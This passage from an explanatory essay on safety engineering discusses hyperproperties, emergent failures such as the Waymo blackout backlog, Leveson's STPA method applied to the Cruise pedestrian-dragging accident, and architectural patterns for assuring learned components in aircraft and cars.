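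Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call conditions of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so an inspector has to judge the system's runs together. Rushby classes secure information flow as a hyperproperty and adds that engineers can enforce any hyperproperty through a stricter condition on single runs. In the example, they could forbid the output software from reading the secret. This would prevent the leak but also rule out harmless software that reads the secret only to check that it is intact.

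Many safety constraints do not have this difficulty. "The doors shall never open while the train is moving" applies to each run separately, so a single bad run violates it. Computer scientists call any condition of this form a "safety property", even if nobody could get hurt. Gleirscher and Kugele trace the term to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work, which contrasts it with liveness, the condition that something good eventually happens. Refinement preserves safety properties, but they can still be hard to divide. The goal for the lift doors has this form, and its two subgoals still failed to guarantee it.

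Analysts can rely less on averages than on limits. If a specification lets the detector take between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds, an analyst may assume an average of 0.3 seconds, but a supplier can meet the specification with a detector that always takes 0.5 seconds. Safety targets expressed as rates need the same care, because engineers cannot judge a rate from a single run.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

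In all these cases somebody knew the goal. Rushby considers a team that has verified its components and every property it required of the assembled system. The system can still fail in use by violating a property nobody thought of, which he calls an unanticipated requirement. The team would have found the failure if it had tried to verify that property, but the property may involve terms that the component teams do not use. "Collision", for example, is not defined for a brake or an accelerator.

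Rushby also describes unanticipated interactions. Engineers verify that components A and B together deliver one property, and that A and C deliver another. When they connect all three, some behaviour of C disturbs A and B, and the first property fails even though A and B behave correctly.

One of his examples of emergent misbehaviour is the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Warning devices in the two aircraft told one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have separated them. An air traffic controller, unaware of these instructions, told the first crew to descend. That crew obeyed him while the other followed its device's instruction, so both aircraft descended and collided. The devices had coordinated their instructions correctly, but that coordination did not include the controller.

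A similar problem can arise among many copies of the same machine, as it did with Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they had worked in smaller outages.

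World Journal's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次*, a Chinese-language report based on the San Francisco Chronicle's reporting, gives a figure of 1,593 "stoppage events". Waymo at first refused to disclose the figure and gave it to the state regulator only after a judge rebuked its lawyers. Waymo had 70 remote operators on duty. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

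Suppose each request takes an operator one minute, so 70 operators can answer 70 requests a minute. If the cars send 20 a minute, almost every car gets a prompt answer. If they send 80, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes. This backlog forms even though every car has followed the rule to stop and ask when unsure and every operator has answered at the expected speed.

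In Zave and Jackson's scheme, this cautious rule belongs to S and relies on the assumption in K that an operator will answer soon. That assumption is reasonable as long as cars ask for help at unrelated times, but a power cut makes many of them ask at once, just as low sun blinds both functions that share a camera.

News reports differ somewhat on the cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that the mobile network also failed and cars lost contact with their base. That would make the same assumption false in another way, and both problems may have occurred. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require operators to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

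The case only partly fits Rushby's idea of an unanticipated requirement. Waymo does not mention a limit on how many cars may stand waiting at once in its account. But Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that accounted for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. Some people outside the company therefore knew of the danger, even if no regulator had set a binding requirement to address it.

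Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. On 4 July 2026 its robotaxis stalled in traffic again, this time in the crowds at a fireworks display. Tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The mayor then asked the state to require companies to keep disabled vehicles from blocking traffic lanes and to show through testing that their cars can handle large public events. Waymo's earlier update had addressed one cause of blocked streets, while the mayor's proposal would make each company responsible for keeping its whole fleet from blocking them, whatever the cause.

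### Whether "emergent" only means unanalysed

Smith describes the road conditions during the power cut as unusual but foreseeable. If someone could have predicted the backlog with simple arithmetic, calling it emergent may look like an excuse for not doing the analysis.

The most common definitions invite this objection. Johnson, in *What are Emergent Properties*, says that emergent properties can be thought of as unexpected behaviours that come from interactions between components and their environment, and reports considerable disagreement about their nature. Sources also disagree about the technical terms. SEBoK's *Emergence* uses "strong emergence" for behaviour first observed in simulation or testing or, worse, once the system is in service. The Engineering Professors' Council's *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems* reserves the term for properties that are irreducible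 in principle, such as consciousness, and counts most engineering cases as weak emergence, which is predictable in theory but not computable in practice.

Rushby largely accepts the objection. He suspects that "emergence" is "more glitter than substance" and attributes emergent misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements people will care about, how the components behave or how they interact. Traffic jams look emergent in a model where every driver travels at a chosen speed. Once the modeller adds the rule that faster cars cannot overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake, the model produces jams and they no longer seem emergent.

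The objection succeeds if "emergent" means unexpected. In that sense, the label does not explain why an accident happened, and a property stops being emergent once someone explains it. But the objection does not affect Reich's definition, which does not depend on what anyone knows. Engineers have a formula for a circuit's resonance frequency, yet the frequency is still emergent under Reich's definition because the components have no resonance frequencies from which to derive it.

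In *System-of-Systems Complexity*, Kopetz (2013) likewise allows emergent properties to be either expected or unforeseen. He describes them as properties that disappear when the system is separated into its parts, and gives deadlock as an example. In a deadlock, one program might hold a file and wait for a printer while another holds the printer and waits for the file, so neither can continue. Each program works when it runs alone. Programmers know how to prevent deadlock, for instance by making every program request the file before the printer, but they have to agree on one order for all the programs.

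For most engineered systems, a complete description of every component, including how it responds to all the others, would probably be enough to calculate any property of the whole. But relying on such a description gives up the main advantage of component requirements, which is that a team can work from a short statement without knowing everything about the rest of the system. Rushby notes that for some complex systems there may be no accurate description simpler than the system itself.

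He therefore proposes limiting how components can affect each other, so that local properties combine more reliably. Designers can, for example, prevent one program from writing into another's memory or taking all the processor's time. Physical connections are harder to control. In 2000, a Concorde crashed near Paris after a piece of a burst tyre struck the wing and ruptured a fuel tank, although the tyres and the fuel system had no designed connection.

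## Finding safety constraints by working back from losses

Rushby's advice to limit how components affect each other helps only if engineers know which effects are dangerous. Nancy Leveson proposes starting from the losses people want to avoid and working back to what each part of the system must and must not do. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in a handbook for practising engineers.

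### Safety as a control problem

Older methods of hazard analysis treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a pressure tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal bursts, and fragments injure someone nearby. Engineers can break the chain by using thicker metal or putting a barrier around the tank. If they know how often each event happens, they can also estimate how often the whole chain will occur. Leveson and Thomas accept this reasoning for mostly mechanical systems, but argue that it works only when components act independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and do not affect each other through feedback loops.

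One of their counterexamples comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The motion of the ferries triggered the devices in parked cars, and ferry service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks, although every device had worked as intended.

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when a system's controls do not keep its behaviour within its safety constraints. A controller, which may be a computer or a person, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses commands using a control algorithm (a set of rules) and a process model (its information about the state of the process). Under STAMP, a broken component can cause an accident, but so can a normal command given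 at the wrong moment or a process model that no longer matches the actual state of the process.

Air traffic control is an example. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many aircraft might arrive at Heathrow at five o'clock. Controllers keep aircraft apart, which no single crew could do, and sometimes delay one flight for the benefit of the rest. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include managers, regulators, insurance and the law.

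Missing feedback can cause problems even when the equipment is sound. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although identical pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The best remedy was to add the dip to the software rather than fit stronger pedals.

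The loss of Mars Polar Lander fits the same pattern. When its legs unfolded, the software's process model changed to "landed" while the craft was still descending. The specification did not warn the programmers about the legs' false signals, and Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. If Leveson and Thomas are right, this sensible decision made an incomplete specification dangerous.

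### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

A more recent case involves Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise (2024) later filed reports from two investigations it had commissioned with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

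The pedestrian crossed against the signal at about half past nine in the evening. She passed in front of the Cruise car, which was empty, and stopped in the next lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, about 21 feet ahead of it. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at nearly 19 miles an hour. Its front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

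Experts disagree about the first of the car's two movements. Cruise's consultants at Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian only by starting to brake as soon as she landed in its lane, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, replies that there was an earlier warning, because almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the car's predictions were consistent with a collision between her and the Nissan. But the software checked only whether either of them would cross the car's path.

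The second movement is easier to judge. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The car drove on because of several errors and design decisions:

| Part of the system | What happened | Error or design |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The lidar, a laser sensor, could see only the pedestrian's raised leg just before impact, so the software had her position wrong | Wrong result from working sensors |
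| Collision detector | It used that position and recorded a side impact, not a frontal one | Wrong result from wrong input |
| Stopping rule | It selected a pull-over for a side impact, where a frontal one would have led to an emergency stop | As designed |
| Map | The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software looked for another place to stop | Error in the data |
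| Wheel monitoring | It stopped the car when one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others | As designed, though not to detect trapped people |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Yet NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's summary of its investigation, records that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a defect in their driving software. Both can be true if a fault means a departure from the design and a defect can lie in the design itself. The map does not fit this distinction well, because wrong data are an error however the terms are defined. Koopman calls it a "functional insufficiency" when a component works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

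The car pulled over and dragged the pedestrian because its software had the location of the impact wrong. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have been enough to prevent this, because after a collision the software already treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The map error was probably also necessary, since with a correct map the car would have accepted the lane it was in. An engineer who examined either error alone could have concluded that a car in the outermost lane would stay where it was.

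Almost all of these details come from Cruise's consultants, and parts of Exponent's report are blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. His timeline combines the two reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

### From losses to unsafe commands

STPA starts from a list of losses, drawn up by the people with a stake in the system, and a decision about where the system ends. From these, analysts write a list of hazards, usually no more than ten, and turn each into a constraint. For a robotaxi, the losses might be injury to anyone on the road and delay to emergency vehicles. One hazard is that the car moves while a person is underneath or touching it, which becomes the constraint that the car must not move in that situation. Another hazard is that the car is stopped where it blocks traffic or other vehicles may hit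 it.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to mention components at this stage. A hazard worded as "the collision detector fails" would draw attention to one cause and away from the map, the stopping rule and anything else that could set the car moving.

In the second step, analysts use the hazards and constraints to draw a control structure, a diagram of the controllers with commands running down and feedback running up. They also list what each controller is responsible for. In a simplified version for Cruise, the lowest controller is the driving software, which controls the steering, motor and brakes. The remote assistance staff in Arizona are above it, followed by the company's managers and then the regulators.

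Such a diagram would have shown weak feedback at every level. The driving software had no reliable information about the space under the car. The remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. According to Koopman, the company first classed the accident as a minor collision, and its crisis team did not establish until 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

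Regulators depended on Cruise for feedback. The company's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The staff who gave the briefings did not mention it and planned to let a video show it, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably spoiled the video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which says it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

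The third step takes each command in the control structure and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action, shown here for the command to pull over after a collision:

| Type | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car stays in a fast lane although nobody is near it | Other vehicles may hit it |
| Given | The car pulls over with a person underneath | It drags the person |
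| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car pulls over before anyone has checked where the person is | It may drag the person |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car keeps pulling over after something resists its wheels | It drags the person further |

The accident in the last row also happened in San Francisco. The traction control reacted to the trapped pedestrian 3.8 seconds after the impact, but the car did not come to rest until five seconds later.

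Analysts then reverse each entry to get a constraint on the controller. The second and third rows give a rule for pulling over: after a collision that may have involved a person, the driving software must not move the car until it or a remote operator has confirmed that nobody is underneath or touching it. Koopman reaches much the same conclusion without using STPA. He says the position of every vulnerable road user should be unambiguous before the car moves, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified.

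In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could arise. The controller may have failed, its rules may be wrong, another controller may have given it an unsafe instruction, or its process model may be false. The Cruise accident combined a questionable rule with two false entries in the process model, for the side of the impact and the edge of the lane.

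Analysts also look for cases where the controller gives a suitable command but the process does not respond as expected. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reverse thrust did not deploy. The pilots expected it to deploy and increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards into an embankment.

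Cruise could address each scenario separately by correcting the map, improving the tracking near the bumper or changing the rule for side impacts. The constraint on moving is more general, because it also covers a person who really is hit by the side of the car and then falls under a wheel. In its recall, Cruise described the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary", and it told NHTSA that a car with the new software would have stayed still on 2 October.

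The constraint has drawbacks. Stationary Cruise cars had already drawn public criticism for blocking streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that this may have encouraged the designers to make cars clear the lane quickly. A car on fire or on a railway crossing may also have to move at once. A remote operator could make such exceptions, but as Waymo found during the power cut, cars that wait for operators can form a queue.

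### What hindsight adds

This derivation looks easy because everyone now knows which command to examine. If a driving system has 20 commands, and the analysts consider all four types in ten situations each, they have 800 entries to review. Those entries would include "pulls over with a person underneath" only if the analysts had listed a person under the car as one of the ten situations.

Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an accident. The exact sequence, in which a second car threw her into the lane, was unlikely. But an STPA analyst would not have needed to imagine it, only to ask whether someone could be under the car after a collision. A cyclist who falls in front of the car can also end up there.

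Cruise's designers had considered part of the problem. Their software ranked collisions by the likely severity of injury and treated unidentified objects as people. They may have allowed a pull-over after a side impact because a person hit by the side of a car is usually next to it, not under it. The fourth step of STPA would have prompted them to ask what happens if the recorded side is wrong. Neither investigation covered Cruise's safety engineering, so neither shows which hazard analyses its engineers carried out or whether anyone raised this case.

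### A control structure before the hardware

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA before anyone has chosen the hardware. The control structure can then serve as a conceptual architecture, which shows who makes each decision and what information they use, but not which computers or cables are involved. Engineers develop the physical architecture from this conceptual architecture.

In the handbook's main example, an aircraft must slow down within a set time after landing or after an abandoned take-off. The engineers add a wheel-braking system to the diagram and decide that both the crew and an automatic controller may command it. They give each controller its responsibilities, then work out what information it needs to carry them out. A controller that must pulse the brakes in a skid has to detect the skid, so it needs the wheel speeds. The engineers choose sensors and valves later.

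Like the function-first approach, this sequence divides a system into activities. But each responsibility comes from a safety constraint, and engineers identify the feedback it requires at the same time. For example, a robotaxi would need information about the space under the car to satisfy a constraint on moving after a collision. Designers could get that information from a new sensor, the existing cameras or a remote operator.

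The Cruise car already had some of this information. Its wide-angle left camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car therefore needed a better link between its camera images and the decision to move. Engineers are more likely to notice that need on a diagram of how information flows than on a list of sensors.

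Leveson and Thomas argue for starting early, citing a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition by Frola and Miller, who claimed that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions are made at the concept stage. That figure is old, and software has made some decisions easier to reverse. For example, Cruise filed its recall five weeks after the accident, with a software update as the remedy, whereas adding a sensor under every car would have taken longer.

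Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show physical distances between components or how a fire might spread. The Concorde crash depended on the position of a fuel tank relative to a tyre, and the Cruise accident depended partly on what the lidar could detect close to the car. Engineers also need physical drawings to find such dangers.

### Requirements as the output

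STPA produces requirements. In the braking example, the analysts find that automatic braking during a normal take-off would be unsafe, so they write that the automatic controller must not brake then. Leveson words such constraints with "must" instead of "shall", but an engineer can still assign the constraint to the brake controller and test it. The handbook lists requirements and test cases among the uses of an analysis.

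The critics' best-known method therefore gives little support to the strong version of their claim, that safety should not be a requirement at all. It supports the weak version, because the analysts derive the brake controller's constraint by examining what braking would do to the whole aircraft at a particular moment, rather than by dividing up a safety figure for the aircraft.

Meeting every constraint on the list does not prove that the system is safe, because the list may omit something, like the unknown remainder X in Black and Koopman's approach. Many of the constraints are also unfinished. One constraint in the handbook requires the controller to brake "within TBD [to be determined] seconds" of touchdown. STPA shows that there must be a limit, but engineers have to find the number through calculation or testing.

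### Objections to the method

STPA does not produce probabilities, which is a drawback for anyone who has to show a regulator that a risk is acceptably small. Leveson replies that nobody knows the probabilities early in a project, when the analysis is most useful. Software does not fail at random the way a worn part does, and people are poor at estimating rare events. She reports that real projects have dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even though analysts using STPA found plausible ways for them to occur.

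Aviation engineers set numerical targets, for example that an aircraft should lose all wheel braking on fewer than 5 in 10 million flights. Leveson thinks they cannot ensure this when the brakes depend heavily on software. The handbook also describes a lithium-ion aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also cut power to the valves that should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft.

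The battery estimate was badly wrong, but engineers still need estimates when constraints conflict. If 10 in every 1,000 robotaxi collisions leave a person under the car, and 2 in every 1,000 cars are hit from behind while waiting for an operator, waiting is clearly better. On a motorway, other vehicles might hit 50 in 1,000 waiting cars at high speed, which would make the choice much harder. STPA identifies both dangers, and analysts can rank them by the severity of the loss, but either could kill someone, so analysts also need to know how often each happens.

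Cruise's own record included too few pedestrian injuries to show reliably how often a person ends up under the car. Cruise's lawyers describe the October accident as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. NHTSA counted three collisions that injured pedestrians in the reports it examined, possibly because it counted different vehicles or a different period. The small number of cases supports Leveson's view that a team should not drop a hazard because the team has rarely or never seen it happen.

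A second objection is that analysts cannot prove they have found everything. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but the claim covers only the types. A controller either gives a command or does not, and if it does, the command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. An analyst can consider all four types and still overlook a particular situation. The handbook's lists of possible causes sometimes end in "etc.", and analysts who begin from known losses will not look for a loss that nobody has listed.

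Other methods of hazard analysis cannot guarantee a complete list either, so this is not a reason to avoid STPA. But some "unknown unknowns" will remain unknown, which counts against the handbook's suggestion that STPA identifies them early in development.

The results also depend on who does the analysis, because people choose the situations and write the scenarios. The handbook requires analysts to link every unsafe command to a hazard, so a command without a link may reveal a missing hazard. If they mistake a command for feedback, the next step will usually uncover the same problem anyway. These checks make an analysis more consistent, but they would not have led anyone to consider a person under the car.

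### Comparisons with older methods

Engineers often compare STPA with two older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, they ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, as in STPA, they work back from a bad outcome. They start with an unwanted event and trace its possible causes, joining them with "and" where several must occur together and "or" where one is enough.

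Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has done better than older methods in all of the many comparisons carried out. They report that it found every scenario the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all, and that it took much less time and money. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause.

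These claims are hard to assess from the handbook, which does not describe the systems or the analysts, or give the number of scenarios each method produced. For details, it refers readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops. Leveson created STPA, and people who present at a workshop devoted to it are more likely to have had good results than others who tried it. Even the number of scenarios would not be enough to compare the methods, since one analyst may list as five scenarios what another treats as one.

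The Cruise accident suggests a smaller difference between the methods. An FMEA could have included the entry "collision detector reports the wrong side", with the wrong stopping response as its effect. A fault tree for "car moves with a person underneath" could have joined that error to the mislabelled map with an AND gate. A capable analyst could therefore have foreseen the accident using a fault tree, if they had first thought of that top event.

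STPA's advantage is clearer in examining the stopping rule. Analysts using the older methods usually look for departures from the design, and pulling over after a side impact was part of the design. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe, so an STPA team would have had to ask when pulling over could hurt someone, even if every component worked.

In a fair test, equally experienced teams would get the design documents for a system that later had an accident, without being told about the accident. Each team would use one method for the same number of hours. Independent judges would then check whether the team's results included the cause and how many of its other warnings were worth acting on. The cases in which analysts did not know about the accident come closest to this test, but they would be stronger evidence if the handbook included the number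 of cases and who did the analyses.

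## How the arrangement of parts decides what must be assured

Engineers can learn from a hazard analysis what each component must and must not do, but they also have to decide how rigorously to develop it. In aviation, the assurance level a component needs depends on the components around it. A component needs level A, the highest, if a mistake in it can crash the aircraft, but a lower level may be enough if another component would reliably catch the mistake.

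The arrangement matters most for learned components, because engineers have no agreed way to assure them to the highest levels. Fenn and colleagues examine whether any of eight architectural patterns, or standard ways of arranging components, would let engineers use a learned component in an aircraft without having to trust it completely.

### Four patterns from conventional aircraft

One example is a landing aid, a learned component that finds the runway in camera images and sends the runway's position to the autopilot. It can fail by giving a wrong position or none. The table shows four conventional patterns applied to this component. The levels are those usually assigned to conventional software in a function that needs level A overall.

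| Pattern | Arrangement | Failure it mainly addresses | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The landing aid works alone | None | Landing aid A |
| Active-monitor | A monitor disconnects the landing aid or marks its output as invalid | Wrong position | Monitor A, landing aid C |
| Backup | The landing aid reports its own failure and a second system takes over | No position | Landing aid A, backup C |
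| Combined | A monitor switches from the landing aid to a backup | Both | Monitor and backup A, landing aid C |

If the landing aid is the only channel, it must meet every safety requirement on the function, including the limit on failures per hour. Fenn and colleagues know of no broadly accepted way to establish a failure rate or an assurance level for a learned component. They mention one case in which the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean claim to have determined failure rates, but the published version of that work leaves out the method. They would consider a single channel only where the safety requirements are minimal.

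Adding a monitor lets engineers lower the landing aid's assurance level, provided the monitor is simple enough to verify. The monitor might check that the reported runway is within the aircraft's reach, but it would then also accept a nearby taxiway reported as the runway. Engineers could also make it reject the landing aid's output in conditions where the aid performed badly in tests, such as fog, but every extra check makes the monitor harder to verify. This arrangement also works only if losing the landing aid does little harm, so the crew must be able to land without it.

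The backup pattern works only if the landing aid detects its own failure. A computer that stops working is easy to detect, but a neural network that misidentifies a taxiway as the runway still produces output that looks normal. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that learned components can diagnose themselves. They suggest that engineers could reverse the usual levels, assigning C to the landing aid and A to the backup. How good the backup must be then depends on how often it is needed. A backup that climbs away for another attempt may be enough if the landing aid drops out once in 1,000 landings, but if it drops out once in ten, the aircraft needs something closer to a second landing system.

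In the combined pattern, the landing aid doesn't have to diagnose itself, but someone still has to decide when the monitor should switch. Engineers learn where the landing aid performs badly while training and testing it with level C rigour, so the level A monitor relies on a list of conditions that wasn't drawn up to level A standards.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a more general form of the combined pattern. Monitors with trusted inputs observe the untrusted function's inputs, outputs or execution. When they detect a condition that could violate safety, a switch transfers control to an alternative function. The monitors, switch and alternative functions form a wrapper, which engineers must assure to a higher level than the function inside.

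The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the architecture to the problem of testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, with a safe controller ready to take over. Engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system, because the monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the system.

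Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft is descending at 4 metres a second. The backup takes 2 seconds to respond, then slows the descent by 1 metre per second every second. The aircraft loses 8 metres before the backup responds and another 8 (4²/2) before it stops descending, so the monitor must switch to the backup at least 16 metres above the ground. In a downdraught that halves the backup's effect, it must switch at 24 metres. A monitor that cannot measure the downdraught must always use 24 metres, so it will abandon some landings that could have continued. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers know the states from which the backup can recover.

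Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation, and cite a system that automatically prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Designers can define that danger with a terrain map and the aircraft's position and speed. It is harder to define what counts as a wrong answer from a component that interprets images.

### Conditions for a level C function in a level A wrapper

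Under current practice, engineers who put a learned function inside a level A wrapper have to meet three conditions:

1. They must assure the learned function to at least level C, and they may claim this reduction only once in the design.
2. The wrapper must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

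The reduction may be claimed only once, to prevent double counting. If the aircraft's designers have already given the whole landing system a lower level because a second system backs it up, the landing team cannot use its monitor to lower the level again.

Fenn and colleagues think engineers could in principle protect the monitor from the learned function, for example by running the two on separate computers. But they doubt that engineers can assure a learned function to level C or detect all its failures.

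The doubt about level C has weakened since 2023, at least for some functions. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite work showing that learned components can fit conventional assurance processes up to level C in selected uses, such as classifying runway signs. But the international process standard for learned components in aircraft is still in development, and Christensen and colleagues consider the usual verification methods insufficient for higher levels.

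Detecting every failure remains the harder condition. Some monitors look for inputs unlike those in the training data, but many of these are themselves learned. Others check whether the aircraft is inside its operational design domain, which engineers may be unable to describe completely for a component that interprets images. Neither kind helps when the network misinterprets an ordinary-looking image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) groups existing monitors by the type of risky input they address and tests the scheme on camera-based landing. Engineers would probably need to use several types together.

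Taken literally, the condition may make the learned component unnecessary. A monitor that detected every wrong runway position would need a good deal of information about where the runway is, and engineers could perhaps use that information to land the aircraft. A more realistic aim is to detect the failures that would cause harm, early enough for the backup to act.

Adding more monitors and backups means that something has to choose between them, often under uncertainty. If engineers use another learned component to make this choice, they have to assure that component too. Fenn and colleagues are more hopeful when engineers can specify the choice precisely, because they may then be able to verify even a learned implementation mathematically.

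### Where the learned function ends

Engineers also have to decide which software belongs to the learned function. Conventional software usually resizes a camera image, evens out its brightness and deals with missing values before a neural network processes it. More software then turns the network's output into a position.

If all of this counts as part of the landing aid, developers can build it to level C. The monitor needs some of the same processing, so they may be tempted to give it the prepared image instead of the raw one. But then the level A monitor depends on level C software. If that software crops the runway out of the image, the network and the monitor both work from the bad image. To avoid this, developers would have to raise the shared software to level A, which is expensive.

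If only the network counts as the learned function, the software around it needs the same level as the monitor from the start. Fenn and colleagues also describe a compromise in which engineers move the operations that need high assurance, such as checking that the camera signal is valid, into a separate component. Routine steps, such as adjusting numbers to the range the network expects, stay inside the level C boundary.

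Giving the monitor its own raw images can also create a timing problem. The network and the monitor may take different times to process an image, so the monitor could compare the network's answer with a later image. An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second travels 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so the monitor might report a disagreement even when both answers are correct.

### When a check on perception needs perception

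In the value overriding pattern, a learned component estimates the uncertainty of each answer it gives. If the uncertainty is too high, conventional software replaces the answer with a safe one. Groß and colleagues proposed versions of this pattern for self-driving cars in 2022.

For example, a learned component could estimate the road's grip. If the automated car described earlier must always be able to stop within 30 metres, it can drive at about 57 kilometres an hour on a dry road, where it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road with half the grip, it must stay below about 44 kilometres an hour. When the estimate is too uncertain, the software assumes the road is wet and slows the car to 44 kilometres an hour.

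This pattern protects the car only if the component's uncertainty estimates are reliable. If the component reports with high confidence that a wet road is dry, nothing overrides the answer and the car drives at 57. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work for critical systems, cites evidence that such estimates become less reliable when conditions differ from those in training, which is when they matter most. The pattern also requires a worst-case value that engineers can establish independently. They can measure grip on wet roads, but there is no equivalent safe value for whether the shape ahead is a person.

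Other versions of the pattern vary the acceptable uncertainty with the situation, so that a car on an empty road doesn't have to assume the worst. But the car has to perceive that the road is empty. Fenn and colleagues call this requirement circular, since engineers need trustworthy perception to justify trusting perception. They also object that relaxing a margin in apparently safe situations conflicts with the fail-safe principles for aircraft, which call for margins against dangers nobody has foreseen. Small reductions in margin can add up over the years until a system is far riskier than the one regulators approved.

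Comparing several views of the same scene reduces the circularity. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a design for automated vehicles, uses a monitor to exclude learned models whose outputs are inconsistent, and a separate perception path with its own monitor as a fallback. The comparison can catch one model's mistake, but not a mistake that all the models share.

### Bounding boxes that are too small

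Engineers can also correct a learned component's answer in a provably safe way, a pattern that Fenn and colleagues call function modification. In their example, a detector draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object in an image. A car may hit a pedestrian if the box covers only part of them, so conventional software enlarges every box.

Engineers measure the accuracy of a box by its intersection over union, which is the area shared by the drawn and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian's correct box is 40 pixels wide and the detector draws one of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share a strip 30 pixels wide and together span 50, so the score is 0.6. If the software makes the drawn box 1.5 times as wide around the same centre, it covers the pedestrian completely.

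In 2022, Schuster and colleagues proved how much the software must enlarge the boxes to contain the object, given the scores from training. But their proof applies only to scores above zero. If the detector misses the pedestrian entirely, there is no box to enlarge. The method guards against inaccurate positions but not against missed objects, which are the more obvious danger, so engineers need a second detector or a monitor to catch them. Larger boxes may also make the car brake for empty road beside a pedestrian.

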